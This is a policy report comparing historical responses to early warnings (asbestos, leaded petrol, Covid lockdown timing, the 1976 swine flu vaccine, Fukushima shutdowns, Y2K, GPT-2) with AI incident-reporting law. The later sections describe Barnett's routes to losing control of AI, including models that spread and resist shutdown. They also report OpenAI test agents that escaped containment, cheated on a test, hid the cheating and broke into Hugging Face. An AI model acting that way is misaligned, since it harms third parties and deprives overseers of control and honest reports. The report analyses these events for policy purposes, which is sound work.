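Asbestos is a mineral that splits into fine fibres and does not burn, so manufacturers put it in insulation, brake linings and many other products. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that its dust was injuring workers' lungs. A year later a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a patient who said that ten people had worked in his room when he started and that he was the only one still alive.

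Murray told a government inquiry about him in 1906, but added that factories were now taking more trouble over dust. Nobody checked the story about the nine dead colleagues, and the inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease. Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, describe what followed in Britain:

| Year | What people learned | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| 1898 | Asbestos dust injures workers' lungs | Nothing |
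| 1930 | 66% of workers with at least 20 years' service have asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs | Set dust rules in 1931, but brought only two prosecutions by 1968 |
| 1955 | Workers with at least 20 years' exposure have ten times the usual risk of lung cancer | Set a new dust limit in 1969 that took no account of cancer |
| 1960 | A few months' exposure can cause mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen | Licensed asbestos work in 1984 and adopted a full ban in 1998 |

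Mesothelioma appears about 40 years after a person first breathes asbestos dust, and usually kills within a year. Suppose a factory's dust gives 100 workers a year a cancer that kills them 40 years later. None of them die of it for the first 40 years. If the government closes the factory on the day the first worker dies, about 4,000 workers will already have breathed in enough dust to kill them, and nearly all of those deaths will be still to come.

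The long gap also gave the industry an argument that was almost impossible to refute. Factories gradually became less dusty, so managers could always blame current deaths on earlier, dustier conditions. It took another 20 to 40 years to find out whether the newer conditions were safe, and by then they had changed again. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". An AI company can make a similar argument when an incident involves a model it has already replaced, though many faults in a new model will show up much sooner than a cancer.

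Healthy survivors were misleading too. When Gee visited British asbestos plants in the 1980s as a union safety adviser, workers pointed to the pensioners who came to the annual party after 20 or 30 years in the factory, a group that excluded anyone who had died.

By about 2000, researchers expected asbestos to kill 250,000 to 400,000 people in the European Union over the next 35 years. The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. A 1999 study for Greenpeace Netherlands estimated that a ban in 1965, soon after most experts accepted the link with mesothelioma, would have prevented about 34,000 of the 52,600 cases of disease expected between 1969 and 2030, or roughly 1,200 for each year of delay. It would also have saved 41 billion guilders (about €19 billion) in building and compensation costs. Greenpeace is a campaigning organisation, so its figures need some caution, but a large saving is plausible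 because so much of the exposure came after 1965.

It is less clear that Britain should have acted in 1898. Bartrip (1998), in *Too little too late*, argues that the early warnings were isolated remarks that look compelling only in hindsight, and that there was no compelling medical evidence until the late 1920s. That is a fair defence of not banning asbestos in 1906, but it doesn't excuse the failure to investigate, since an inspector could have traced the nine colleagues in a few weeks. The Dutch estimate avoids this dispute because it starts in 1965.

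Asbestos also had benefits. It insulated boilers and slowed fires, and *The Lancet* argued in 1967 that it could save more lives than it endangered. But substitutes for most uses existed by the 1970s, and some American refineries had used mineral wool since the 1940s. The US Environmental Protection Agency did not announce its ban on the remaining uses until March 2024, according to Scientific American's *Asbestos Is Finally Banned in the U.S.*

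### Leaded petrol: who has to prove what

In 1921 engineers at General Motors found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, a fault in which fuel ignites at the wrong moment. People had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In October 1924 five workers died after making the additive at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey. Several cities and states banned leaded petrol, its makers suspended sales, and the US surgeon general called a conference in Washington for 20 May 1925.

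The dead workers had handled the concentrated additive, but the conference had to consider the danger to millions of people who would breathe small amounts of lead from exhaust for years. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, had predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public noticed. Robert Kehoe, a doctor who advised the manufacturers, replied that they would give up the product if anyone could show it was dangerous, but not because of opinions.

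Kehoe's position, though it sounds reasonable, meant that the fuel would stay on sale until somebody else proved the harm. A landlord who promises to replace a heater once the tenant proves that it is making him ill has a similar arrangement. The tenant has to find and pay for the evidence, and the landlord saves money until the tenant succeeds.

A government committee then examined 252 men, mainly drivers and garage workers. In January 1926 it reported that there were no good grounds for a ban, but warned that wider use might produce different results and asked for further public research. Congress did not fund that research, and for the next four decades the industry paid for most of the research on leaded petrol, much of it in Kehoe's laboratory.

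Kehoe found lead in people who had never worked with it and concluded that a certain amount was natural and harmless. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that the typical American carried about 100 times the natural amount. If Patterson was right, Kehoe's comparison groups were contaminated too.

Lead turned out to do its most important harm to children's brains. No doctor could have seen this harm in a single child, because a child who scores 97 on an intelligence test instead of 100 looks ordinary. Scores vary so much between children that a study would need about 500 exposed and 500 unexposed children to reliably detect a gap of 2.6 points. By the middle of the century, hardly any American children were unexposed.

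The Environmental Protection Agency began reducing lead in petrol in the 1970s, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed to clean their exhaust. In 1985 the agency calculated that cutting the limit from 1.1 grams per gallon to 0.1 would cost refiners about $600 million in 1986 and bring benefits of $7.8 billion. Most of that would come from lower blood pressure in adults, the least certain part of the estimate. Without the blood pressure gains, the estimated benefits were still three times the cost.

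The average lead level in Americans' blood fell by 78% between surveys in 1976–80 and 1988–91, though manufacturers also stopped using lead solder in most food cans over that period. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

In 2022 Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated that childhood exposure to leaded petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, an average of 2.6 each. People born in the late 1960s lost about six points on average. The researchers inferred children's exposure before 1976 from petrol use and relied on other studies for lead's effect on intelligence, so the total is uncertain. But nearly all the loss came after 1925, when the industry persuaded the government that critics of leaded petrol should have to prove it was dangerous.

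### Covid-19: harm that grows exponentially

With asbestos, each year of delay added roughly another year's worth of victims. An epidemic is different because each infected person infects others, so delay multiplies the harm. If infections double every *d* days, a delay of *t* days multiplies them by:

2^(t/d)

Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, found that confirmed cases in Europe doubled about every three days before governments intervened. At that rate a delay of one week multiplies infections by 2^(7/3), or about five. The result depends heavily on the doubling time:

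| Doubling time | 3 days' delay | 7 days' delay | 14 days' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 2 times | 5 times | 25 times |
| 5 days | 1.5 times | 2.6 times | 7 times |
| 7 days | 1.3 times | 2 times | 4 times |

British scientists disagreed about the epidemic's doubling time in early 2020. According to *Epidemic interventions*, Imperial College's model used five days, while researchers in Manchester argued that it was closer to three. Anyone who believed the Imperial figure would have expected the epidemic to be about half as large after a week's delay as the Manchester figure implied.

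Officials were also working from old information. Pellis and colleagues found that the effects of a new restriction took at least nine days to show up in the data, and in that time cases could grow eightfold. Deaths came later still. *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (Wood, Wit and colleagues, 2025) uses figures in which half of those who died did so more than 23 days after infection. If infections were doubling every three days, about 200 times as many people caught the virus on a given day as had caught it 23 days earlier. A government that waited for deaths before acting would therefore have greatly underestimated the epidemic.

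The UK government advised people to avoid unnecessary contact on 16 March 2020 and ordered a lockdown on 23 March. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, published in November 2025, concludes that the lockdown should have come a week earlier and that about 23,000 fewer people would have died in England by 1 July as a result.

That number comes from a model in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021). The model estimated that an earlier lockdown would have cut deaths from 48,600 to 25,600 (plausible range 15,900 to 38,400). It could therefore have prevented about 10,000 to 33,000 deaths. A lockdown one week later would have raised deaths to 132,800.

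The model implies that locking down a week earlier would have roughly halved deaths. The simple formula predicts a cut of 80%, but a real epidemic does not stop growing everywhere at once. In Knock and colleagues' model, for example, infections in care homes kept rising after the lockdown began. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* used another model and estimated that starting the measures a week earlier would have meant 74% fewer cases and 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June. It also suggested that England could have spent 35 days in full lockdown instead of 69.

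The UK's statistics regulator criticised the inquiry's use of the figure. In *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, Humpherson (2026) objected to the claim in the inquiry's executive summary that modelling had "established" the saving. He had also confirmed with one of the modellers that the calculation moved both the voluntary measures and the lockdown a week earlier, so the 23,000 reflects both changes, not just an earlier lockdown. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah accepted for the inquiry that the wording was too definite, but said that its conclusion about timing rested on all the evidence it had heard.

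Wood and colleagues' deeper objection is that Knock and colleagues' model let the rate of contact between people change direction only at 12 chosen dates. When Wood and a colleague rebuilt the model with a more flexible rate and some different assumptions about the disease, they found that infections were already falling before the lockdown. A random survey that asked people with antibodies when their symptoms had started also suggested this. If this is right, the lockdown did not cause infections to start falling in the first wave.

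It could still have saved lives by making infections fall faster. The mathematician Oliver Johnson points out in *Johnson's contribution to the Discussion of 'Statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response'* (2025) that deaths fell by 28% a week during the lockdown of early 2021. If they had fallen by only 10% a week from the same starting point, nearly three times as many people would eventually have died.

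The dispute is mostly about which measures worked, and it does less to weaken the argument about delay. If voluntary measures were enough to stop the growth, starting them a week earlier would have saved many lives, possibly with no lockdown. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist who advised the UK and Scottish governments, agrees in allAfrica's *Inquiry Says Covid Lockdowns Could Have Been Avoided* (2025) that acting earlier can mean acting less drastically, but he calls the modelled figure of 23,000 deaths "contentious". Both points seem right, and the second is a good reason not to treat 23,000 as a measurement.

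The formula applies to AI only where harm spreads or compounds, as it might if a model could copy itself from computer to computer. Rapid growth in users does not by itself make the formula apply, because most uses do no harm and harm per use can fall.

### AI: when the remedy stops working

A late lockdown still slowed the virus, and a late ban still removed lead from petrol, but some people fear that a government could wait to act on AI until no effective remedy is left. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks what would have to happen for governments to lose the ability to restrain AI development. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the most advanced AI, but his question matters to anyone who might want that option later.

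Barnett starts from a plan in which countries would ban training runs that use more than a set amount of computing power, gather AI chips into monitored data centres, restrict research that makes training cheaper, and check on one another. The plan focuses on training because it is much easier to detect than running a model. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

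He lists 15 developments that could defeat such a plan and rates how hard each would be to reverse. These are the main ones:

| Development | Why it weakens control | Barnett's rating |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips spread to places governments cannot track | Developers could train models in secret | Difficult to reverse |
| Training keeps getting cheaper | Smaller, unmonitored sites become sufficient | Almost impossible |
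| New methods get more from less training | A limit on training no longer limits ability | Almost impossible |
| A developer trains a catastrophically dangerous model | Nobody can prove that every copy is gone | Almost impossible |
| Such a model leaks or its developer publishes it | Anyone with a few chips can run it | Almost impossible |
| Such a model can spread and run without people | Shutting it down may fail | Almost impossible |
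| Society comes to depend on AI | Restraint becomes costly and unpopular | Difficult to reverse |
| Countries refuse inspections | Rivals cannot trust one another to comply | Reversible |

The plan could fail quickly because training a model of a given ability takes less computing power each year. Estimates of the yearly drop range from a factor of three to a factor of 60. If a model needs 100,000 chips to train today, a developer could train its equal on 100 chips in a little over six years at the slow rate, or in about 20 months at the fast rate. Governments can restrict further research, but researchers will still know the methods that have already been published.

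Copying is just as hard to undo. The largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Even if a company deleted a dangerous model, it could not prove to a rival country that no copy survived.

Dependence on AI makes it harder to give up, as Henderson feared would happen with leaded petrol. Barnett's plan would reduce this problem by letting people keep using existing models, but stopping further development would still be difficult once companies had invested on the assumption that AI would keep improving.

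Barnett assumes that computing power is a useful guide to danger, although he recognises that new methods could break the link. The AI researcher Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the link is already too uncertain and changes too fast for fixed limits on computing power to work well.

He also assumes that the danger comes mostly from the model itself, and so that the safest course is to prevent its creation. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, disagree. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that danger depends mainly on how people use a model, and that keeping powerful AI in a few hands would make society more fragile. They would rather strengthen defences against misuse and accidents. If they are right, Barnett's proposal to steer small buyers towards renting chips in large data centres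 could do harm even if it worked.

A critic on the other side could challenge his assumption that today's models are not yet catastrophically dangerous. His definition covers any model that someone could modify to help build a dangerous successor, and it is hard to be sure that no existing model fits. If one does, part of the window has already closed.

Barnett admits that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, and he concludes that governments should act early. But the same argument would support acting at almost any time, so it doesn't establish how much they should do now. It is most convincing for his less demanding proposals, such as tracking chips and requiring developers to report what their models can do, which would keep restraint possible without committing governments to it.

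### The trouble with choosing cases in hindsight

Like the cases of early action, asbestos and leaded petrol are not a fair sample, because they are famous for warnings that proved right. They do show how much harm can follow a missed warning. Gee and Greenberg's account comes from the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), which deliberately studied well-known hazards. Suppose a factory inspector in 1900 received 100 reports with as little evidence as Deane's, acted on none of them, and five turned out to be correct. A history of only those five would make the inspector look negligent, even if acting on all 100 would have closed dozens of harmless factories.

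These histories also tend to assume that earlier rules would have worked. Britain had asbestos rules from 1931, but they covered only parts of the manufacturing process, and the government hardly enforced them. Many of the workers who died in the following decades were victims of weak rules and poor enforcement, and an earlier law with the same faults would not have saved them.

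## How often are early warnings wrong, and what does acting on them cost?

Histories of missed warnings leave out false alarms, so Hansen and Tickner looked for those too. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), they collected 88 cases that critics had called false alarms or overregulation, and accepted only four as false alarms.

To count, a case had to pass two tests. Regulators must have suspected a risk and acted to reduce it. Later evidence must then have shown, with a confidence of at least 67%, that the suspected risk did not exist. All four cases that passed were American:

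- In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize, in the mistaken belief that a fungus would again destroy much of the crop.
- In 1976 the government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a flu epidemic that never came.
- In 1977 the government required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in people.
- For years the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was reluctant to let companies kill germs in food with radiation, which turned out to be safe for consumers.

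The study lists a verdict on every case:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The science is unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Nobody made a rule | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

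Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is no reason to avoid precautions where they are warranted, but their result depends heavily on the two tests. The Scientific Alliance, a British group critical of environmental regulation, objected on Cambridge Network that a baseless campaign does not count as a false alarm unless a regulator acts on it. The claim that the MMR vaccine (against measles, mumps and rubella) might cause autism was wrong. Health agencies never restricted the vaccine, but parents acted on the claim. The share of young children in England who had the vaccine fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to 80% in 2003–04, and by 2008 measles was again spreading continuously in Britain.

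The 32 unsettled cases could change the result most. If all of them were false alarms, the total would rise from four to 36, or 41% of the list. *Regulatory False Positives* (Cox, 2007), a reply to an earlier version of the study, argues that some of the "real" risks were never shown to harm anyone. For example, the researchers treated an assumption that children would swallow contaminated soil as evidence that the risk from dioxin was real.

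Even sorting all 88 cases perfectly would not show how often warnings in general are wrong. The list contains only cases that somebody had already called a false alarm, so it omits most warnings that everyone accepts were right, and any mistaken ones that people have forgotten. It also includes ozone depletion, which some critics of regulation had dismissed. The study is better evidence that critics overuse the term "false alarm" than that false alarms are rare.

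### The swine flu campaign of 1976

In early 1976 about a dozen recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died after a forced march. The virus resembled the one that had killed at least 40 million people in 1918–19. Tests showed it had spread to more than 200 recruits, and people under 50 had no antibodies against it. According to Hansen and Tickner, no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic.

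There was also evidence against the warning. Investigators found no cases in the towns around the base. When British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, four developed minor symptoms and the other two had none.

Officials had to decide quickly because flu vaccine was grown in fertilised hens' eggs. Manufacturers had just finished the next season's supply, and if they slaughtered the roosters as usual, they could not start again for several months (Sencer and Millar, 2006, *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*). On 24 March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American, for about $135 million. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until the virus reappeared. Others feared that the flu would then spread faster than anyone could distribute the vaccine.

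Vaccination began on 1 October and reached about 45 million people in ten weeks. No epidemic came. In November, doctors in Minnesota began reporting cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare illness in which the immune system attacks the nerves, sometimes causing paralysis. The government suspended the campaign on 16 December.

*Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program* (1979) reports 1,098 cases of the syndrome over four months, 532 of them in recently vaccinated people. The roughly 170 million unvaccinated Americans had 543 cases, or about 3.2 per million. At that rate, the 45 million vaccinated people would have had about 144 cases anyway, so the vaccine probably caused nearly 400. The study's own estimate, just under one case per 100,000 vaccinations, gives a similar total. In *The Swine Flu Affair*, Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) put the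 risk of death at one in two million, which implies about 20 deaths.

Doctors had reported a few cases of the syndrome after earlier flu vaccines, but the campaign's planners had no good way to measure the risk from the new one. The first trials were to involve 3,000 volunteers. By the rule of three, a trial of that size with no cases can rule out only a risk above one in 1,000, a hundred times the actual risk. Later flu vaccines raised the risk by about one case in a million or not at all, according to NEJM Clinician.

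Support for the campaign began to fall long before the vaccine hurt anyone. Neustadt and Fineberg record that 88% of newspaper editorials were favourable in April but only 66% in May. In October three elderly people died after being vaccinated at the same clinic in Pittsburgh. Investigators found no link between the vaccine and the deaths, but polls from then on showed that steadily fewer people intended to have it. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, and the new administration replaced David Sencer, the head of the Center for Disease Control. This shows that people lost confidence in the campaign, but not that they took the next health warning less seriously.

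Sencer and Millar, who had both worked on the campaign, still defended it 30 years later, arguing that overreaction is better than underreaction when lives are at stake. The 1968 flu pandemic killed about 33,000 Americans, so even a 1% chance of another like it meant 330 expected deaths, far more than the vaccine caused. This is a good argument for making the vaccine, but a weaker one for injecting it in October, when nobody had seen the virus spread between people for eight months and the doses could have stayed in storage.

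### Nuclear shutdowns after Fukushima

Precaution can also do harm when the danger is real. After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, Japan shut down all its other reactors within 14 months and burned more imported fuel instead. Electricity prices rose, by as much as 38% in some regions. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) found that where prices rose more, people used less electricity and more of them died in very cold weather. It estimated that the higher prices caused about 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities, which held 28% of Japan's population.

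Neidell and colleagues cite projections of 130 deaths from the accident's radiation and an estimate of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation. They conclude that ending nuclear production probably killed more people than the accident did. Most of the deaths from the accident also resulted from an attempt to protect people. Many of those who died were frail patients whom rescuers had moved out of hospitals and care homes.

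This comparison does not settle whether the shutdown was a mistake, because closing the other reactors could only prevent another accident. Even if we count only the 21 cities, the shutdown caused about 320 deaths a year, so it would have had to prevent an accident as deadly as Fukushima roughly every four years to prevent as many deaths as it caused, which seems unlikely. But the next accident could have been much worse, since at Fukushima the wind blew most of the radioactive material out to sea. Japan also used the time to write stricter safety rules, although it could have inspected the reactors a few at a time.

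Germany had no accident of its own but closed eight of its 17 reactors in 2011 and the rest by 2023. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha trained a model on hourly power plant records to estimate which plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost power. In 2019 they put the cost at about $12 billion a year, mostly from roughly 1,100 deaths a year caused by air pollution. In the version published in 2022, they lowered their estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year but still concluded that the cost far exceeded any plausible saving from avoided accidents.

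Supporters of the closures reply that the estimates give too little weight to nuclear waste and to how the closures encouraged wind and solar power. Hansen and Tickner make a similar point about the United States, where high costs had halted many reactor projects before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Even so, Germany could have closed its coal plants first and kept the reactors running while it built wind and solar farms.

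### Slower approval of drugs

After thalidomide, Congress passed a law in 1962 that required companies to prove to the FDA that new drugs were effective as well as safe. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the law's effect on patients. He modeled how many new drugs companies had introduced each year before the law, based mainly on the size of the market, and used the model to predict how many they would have introduced afterward without the law. It predicted about 41 a year, but the actual number was about 16. Peltzman concluded that patients had lost far more from having fewer new drugs than they had gained from avoiding useless ones.

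Two later findings weaken that conclusion. First, Henry Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain, which had looser rules. During the 1960s the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. Much of the American decline therefore had other causes, though the American rules still seem to have roughly doubled the cost of a new drug. Second, Peltzman had found little sign that companies sold many useless drugs before 1962, but by 1984 the FDA had reviewed 3,443 products approved under the old law and judged 1,051 of them ineffective.

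Better evidence on delay came after 1992, when Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers, and approval became much faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that earlier access to drugs had saved at least 140,000 years of life, while drugs that the FDA approved in the same period and later withdrew had caused the loss of at most 56,000. But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before the FDA's new deadlines were more likely to have serious safety problems later.

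A shortage of staff caused part of the delay before 1992, and more reviewers could shorten it without lowering the standard of proof. Patients who die waiting for a drug are much harder to identify than patients killed by a bad one. People blame a regulator mostly for the deaths from bad drugs, which gives it a reason to be too cautious.

### The year-2000 bug

If a precaution works, nothing happens, and people may conclude that it was unnecessary. This is often called the prevention paradox, and the year-2000 computer bug is the standard example. To save memory, programmers had long stored years as two digits, so a computer might read "00" as 1900. Governments and companies worldwide spent several hundred billion dollars on checks and repairs, including about $100 billion in the United States, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

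The Y2K bug was real. In the 1990s some shop tills crashed when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000. In Sheffield, England, an uncorrected hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women for several months in 2000, and 154 of them received wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Programmers could also test for the bug by setting the clock forward on a copy of an unrepaired system. In a bank's core systems, these tests found faults that would have stopped payments or corrupted accounts.

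Some countries and organisations may not have needed to spend so much. Italy, Russia and South Korea did far less than the United States or Britain and also had few serious failures, as did many small firms and schools that had barely prepared. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of the work had therefore been wasted, and that organisations could have fixed minor systems after they failed.

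The comparison between countries is not entirely fair, because Russia depended less on computers and countries that started late could use software that American companies had already repaired. These differences matter less for the small firms, many of which worked in the same countries as the big spenders. Most likely, repairs to banks, power grids and other large systems prevented serious trouble, while much of the checking of minor equipment was needless. Tests on unrepaired systems and comparisons with people who did little could show which work was needed, but a good outcome alone could not.

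### GPT-2

A well-known case in AI is GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but released only a much smaller version, because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, impersonate others and automate spam or abuse. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model on 5 November.

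By then it had found no strong evidence of misuse. The fear had some basis. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from *The New York Times*. But convincing text did not cause a wave of fakes, perhaps because people who wanted to spread lies could already write them cheaply.

The delay is probably not why the harm didn't occur. In August two graduate students published their own copy of the full model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing, and no wave of misuse followed that either. By this report's definition GPT-2 was a false alarm, though Hansen and Tickner would not count it, since no regulator acted. The false alarm did little damage, because it delayed the release by less than nine months.

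People who think AI companies exaggerate the danger of their products still cite GPT-2 when a company holds back a new model. Critics at the time included Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at the chip company Nvidia, who accused OpenAI of spreading fear and making its work harder to reproduce. Defenders reply that OpenAI called the decision an experiment, admitted that it might be wrong, and wanted researchers to practise careful release before models became dangerous. They can also point out that the feared misuse arrived with better models. By 2025 NewsGuard, which rates news sites, had identified more than 1,200 sites that published AI-written news with little or no human oversight.

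Both sides have a point, but one mistaken warning about a weak model is very little evidence about a much stronger one.

### Do false alarms make people ignore the next warning?

If a carbon monoxide detector sounds every week for no reason, the tenant will eventually take out the battery. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, warns that false alarms under AI companies' own safety rules similarly "erode credibility" and create pressure to relax standards. This is plausible, but the paper does not measure the effect, and most of the evidence on it comes from weather warnings.

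Tornado warnings are useful to study because forecasters soon learn whether each one was right. About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms. In 2009 Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in places with different false-alarm rates, allowing for other differences such as the strength of the tornado. Where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between areas), expected deaths were 12–29% higher and expected injuries 14–32% higher.

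Survey results are less consistent. JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found in 2019 that a county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether people took shelter. Residents also thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter interviewed people in South Carolina after two hurricanes in 1996 had led to evacuation orders but largely missed the state. For most of them, the first false alarm had played little part in deciding whether to leave before the second hurricane.

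Simmons and Sutter counted deaths and injuries, which matter most, but could not observe why people had failed to take shelter. The surveys relied on what people said they did or would do. Together, the studies suggest that the cry-wolf effect exists but is usually modest, at least when people know the hazard well and the precaution is easy to take. Neither condition holds for frontier AI, where few people have seen the feared disaster and a precaution may cost a company months of sales.

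How people phrase a warning may matter as much as how often their warnings are wrong. In 2015 Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had volunteers decide whether to salt roads, using advice based on overnight forecasts. More false alarms made the volunteers somewhat less likely to follow the advice, but reducing false alarms improved their decisions only slightly. Telling them the probability of freezing helped more, because they could see that a 30% chance might justify salting the roads even if the night stayed warm. OpenAI admitted its doubts about GPT-2 when it announced the model, but many headlines simply called it too dangerous to release.

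## How have governments responded to the warning signs from AI?

Before mid-2026, governments that acted on warnings about frontier AI mostly required companies to disclose more. This kind of rule makes a company report when something goes wrong with its AI systems, but doesn't make it replace them. How much the government learns depends on which incidents the rule covers.

### The rules before July 2026

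California nearly adopted a broad definition of a reportable AI incident. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, undergo yearly audits and be able to shut their models down. They would also have had 72 hours to report any event that demonstrably raised the risk of mass casualties or comparable damage, which could have included near misses.

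Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it set strict standards based on a model's size without properly considering whether people used it in high-risk settings, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). He also warned that smaller models could be just as dangerous, so the bill might give the public a false sense of security. Faced with the evidence dilemma, Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a major catastrophe, but he chose to wait for rules based on more evidence about how AI was developing.

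In September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter AI safety bill, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report any "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days. Developers must alert the authorities within 24 hours if an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

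Four kinds of event count, and three of them require actual harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. Its original text covered near misses in much the same way as SB 1047, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on the understanding that lawmakers would rewrite it to resemble California's law. In July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed a similar law, SB 315, the first in any state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor might find a near miss that a company had no duty to report.

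The EU's AI Act has two reporting duties. The one in Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, but in 2026 the EU agreed to postpone most of its rules for those systems, so the duty will have very little to apply to until they take effect. The rules had been due in August 2026. They will now apply from December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2028 to AI built into products such as toys.

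The EU did not postpone the second duty, which covers the most powerful general-purpose models. Since August 2025 their providers have had to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed, sets deadlines of two to 15 days for these reports.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Deadline | Does a near miss count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | 72 hours | Yes, if it clearly raised the risk of critical harm |
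| California SB 53 | In force | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Only some deception by a model |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts in January 2027 | 72 hours | Much as in California |
| EU, high-risk systems | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 | 2 to 15 days | No |
| EU, most powerful general-purpose models | In force | 2 to 15 days under the code | Generally no, though the code covers serious security breaches |

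### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that AI agents it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face. An agent is a system that uses an AI model and software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. Nobody had told these agents to attack another company.

*Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports testimony from Chris Painter, president of METR, an independent organisation that investigated the incident. Painter told the hearing that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a test of their cybersecurity skills. About 1,200 of the agents communicated through a common message board, where they posted over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. They had found ways to cheat on the test and then spent days trying to hide it.

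The intrusion lasted about two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face found that the agents were apparently seeking the test answers. They accessed five customer datasets, but no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. OpenAI said the event did not affect customer data, presumably meaning its own customers' data.

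The harm was small, but AI certainly caused it, which is less clear for the suicides that followed chatbot use. OpenAI's models had already escaped from test environments and taken advantage of security flaws in the weeks before the attack, but the company did not act on these signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's own technical report.

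The break-in would almost certainly have met SB 1047's definition of a reportable incident, because models acting on their own had escaped their controls and attacked a real company. Whether SB 53 covers it is less clear. Nobody died or was injured, so the event counts only if the agents' efforts to deceive OpenAI showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It seems fair to say they did, but a company's lawyers could argue the opposite. The EU's AI Act generally exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, so an event that starts inside a test may fall outside the law altogether.

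In *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow* (2026), Brad Carson, who runs the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says he wants companies to be required to report incidents during internal training and testing, and to preserve the logs. He points out that the public often cannot yet use the most capable models. METR and Redwood Research, the two outside groups that studied the break-in, could see only what OpenAI allowed them to see.

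### Washington's response

The White House responded within two days, but on 23 July it was only monitoring the incident, according to *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* (Revell, 2026). By 3 August, it had asked AI companies to review a new safety framework, according to *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

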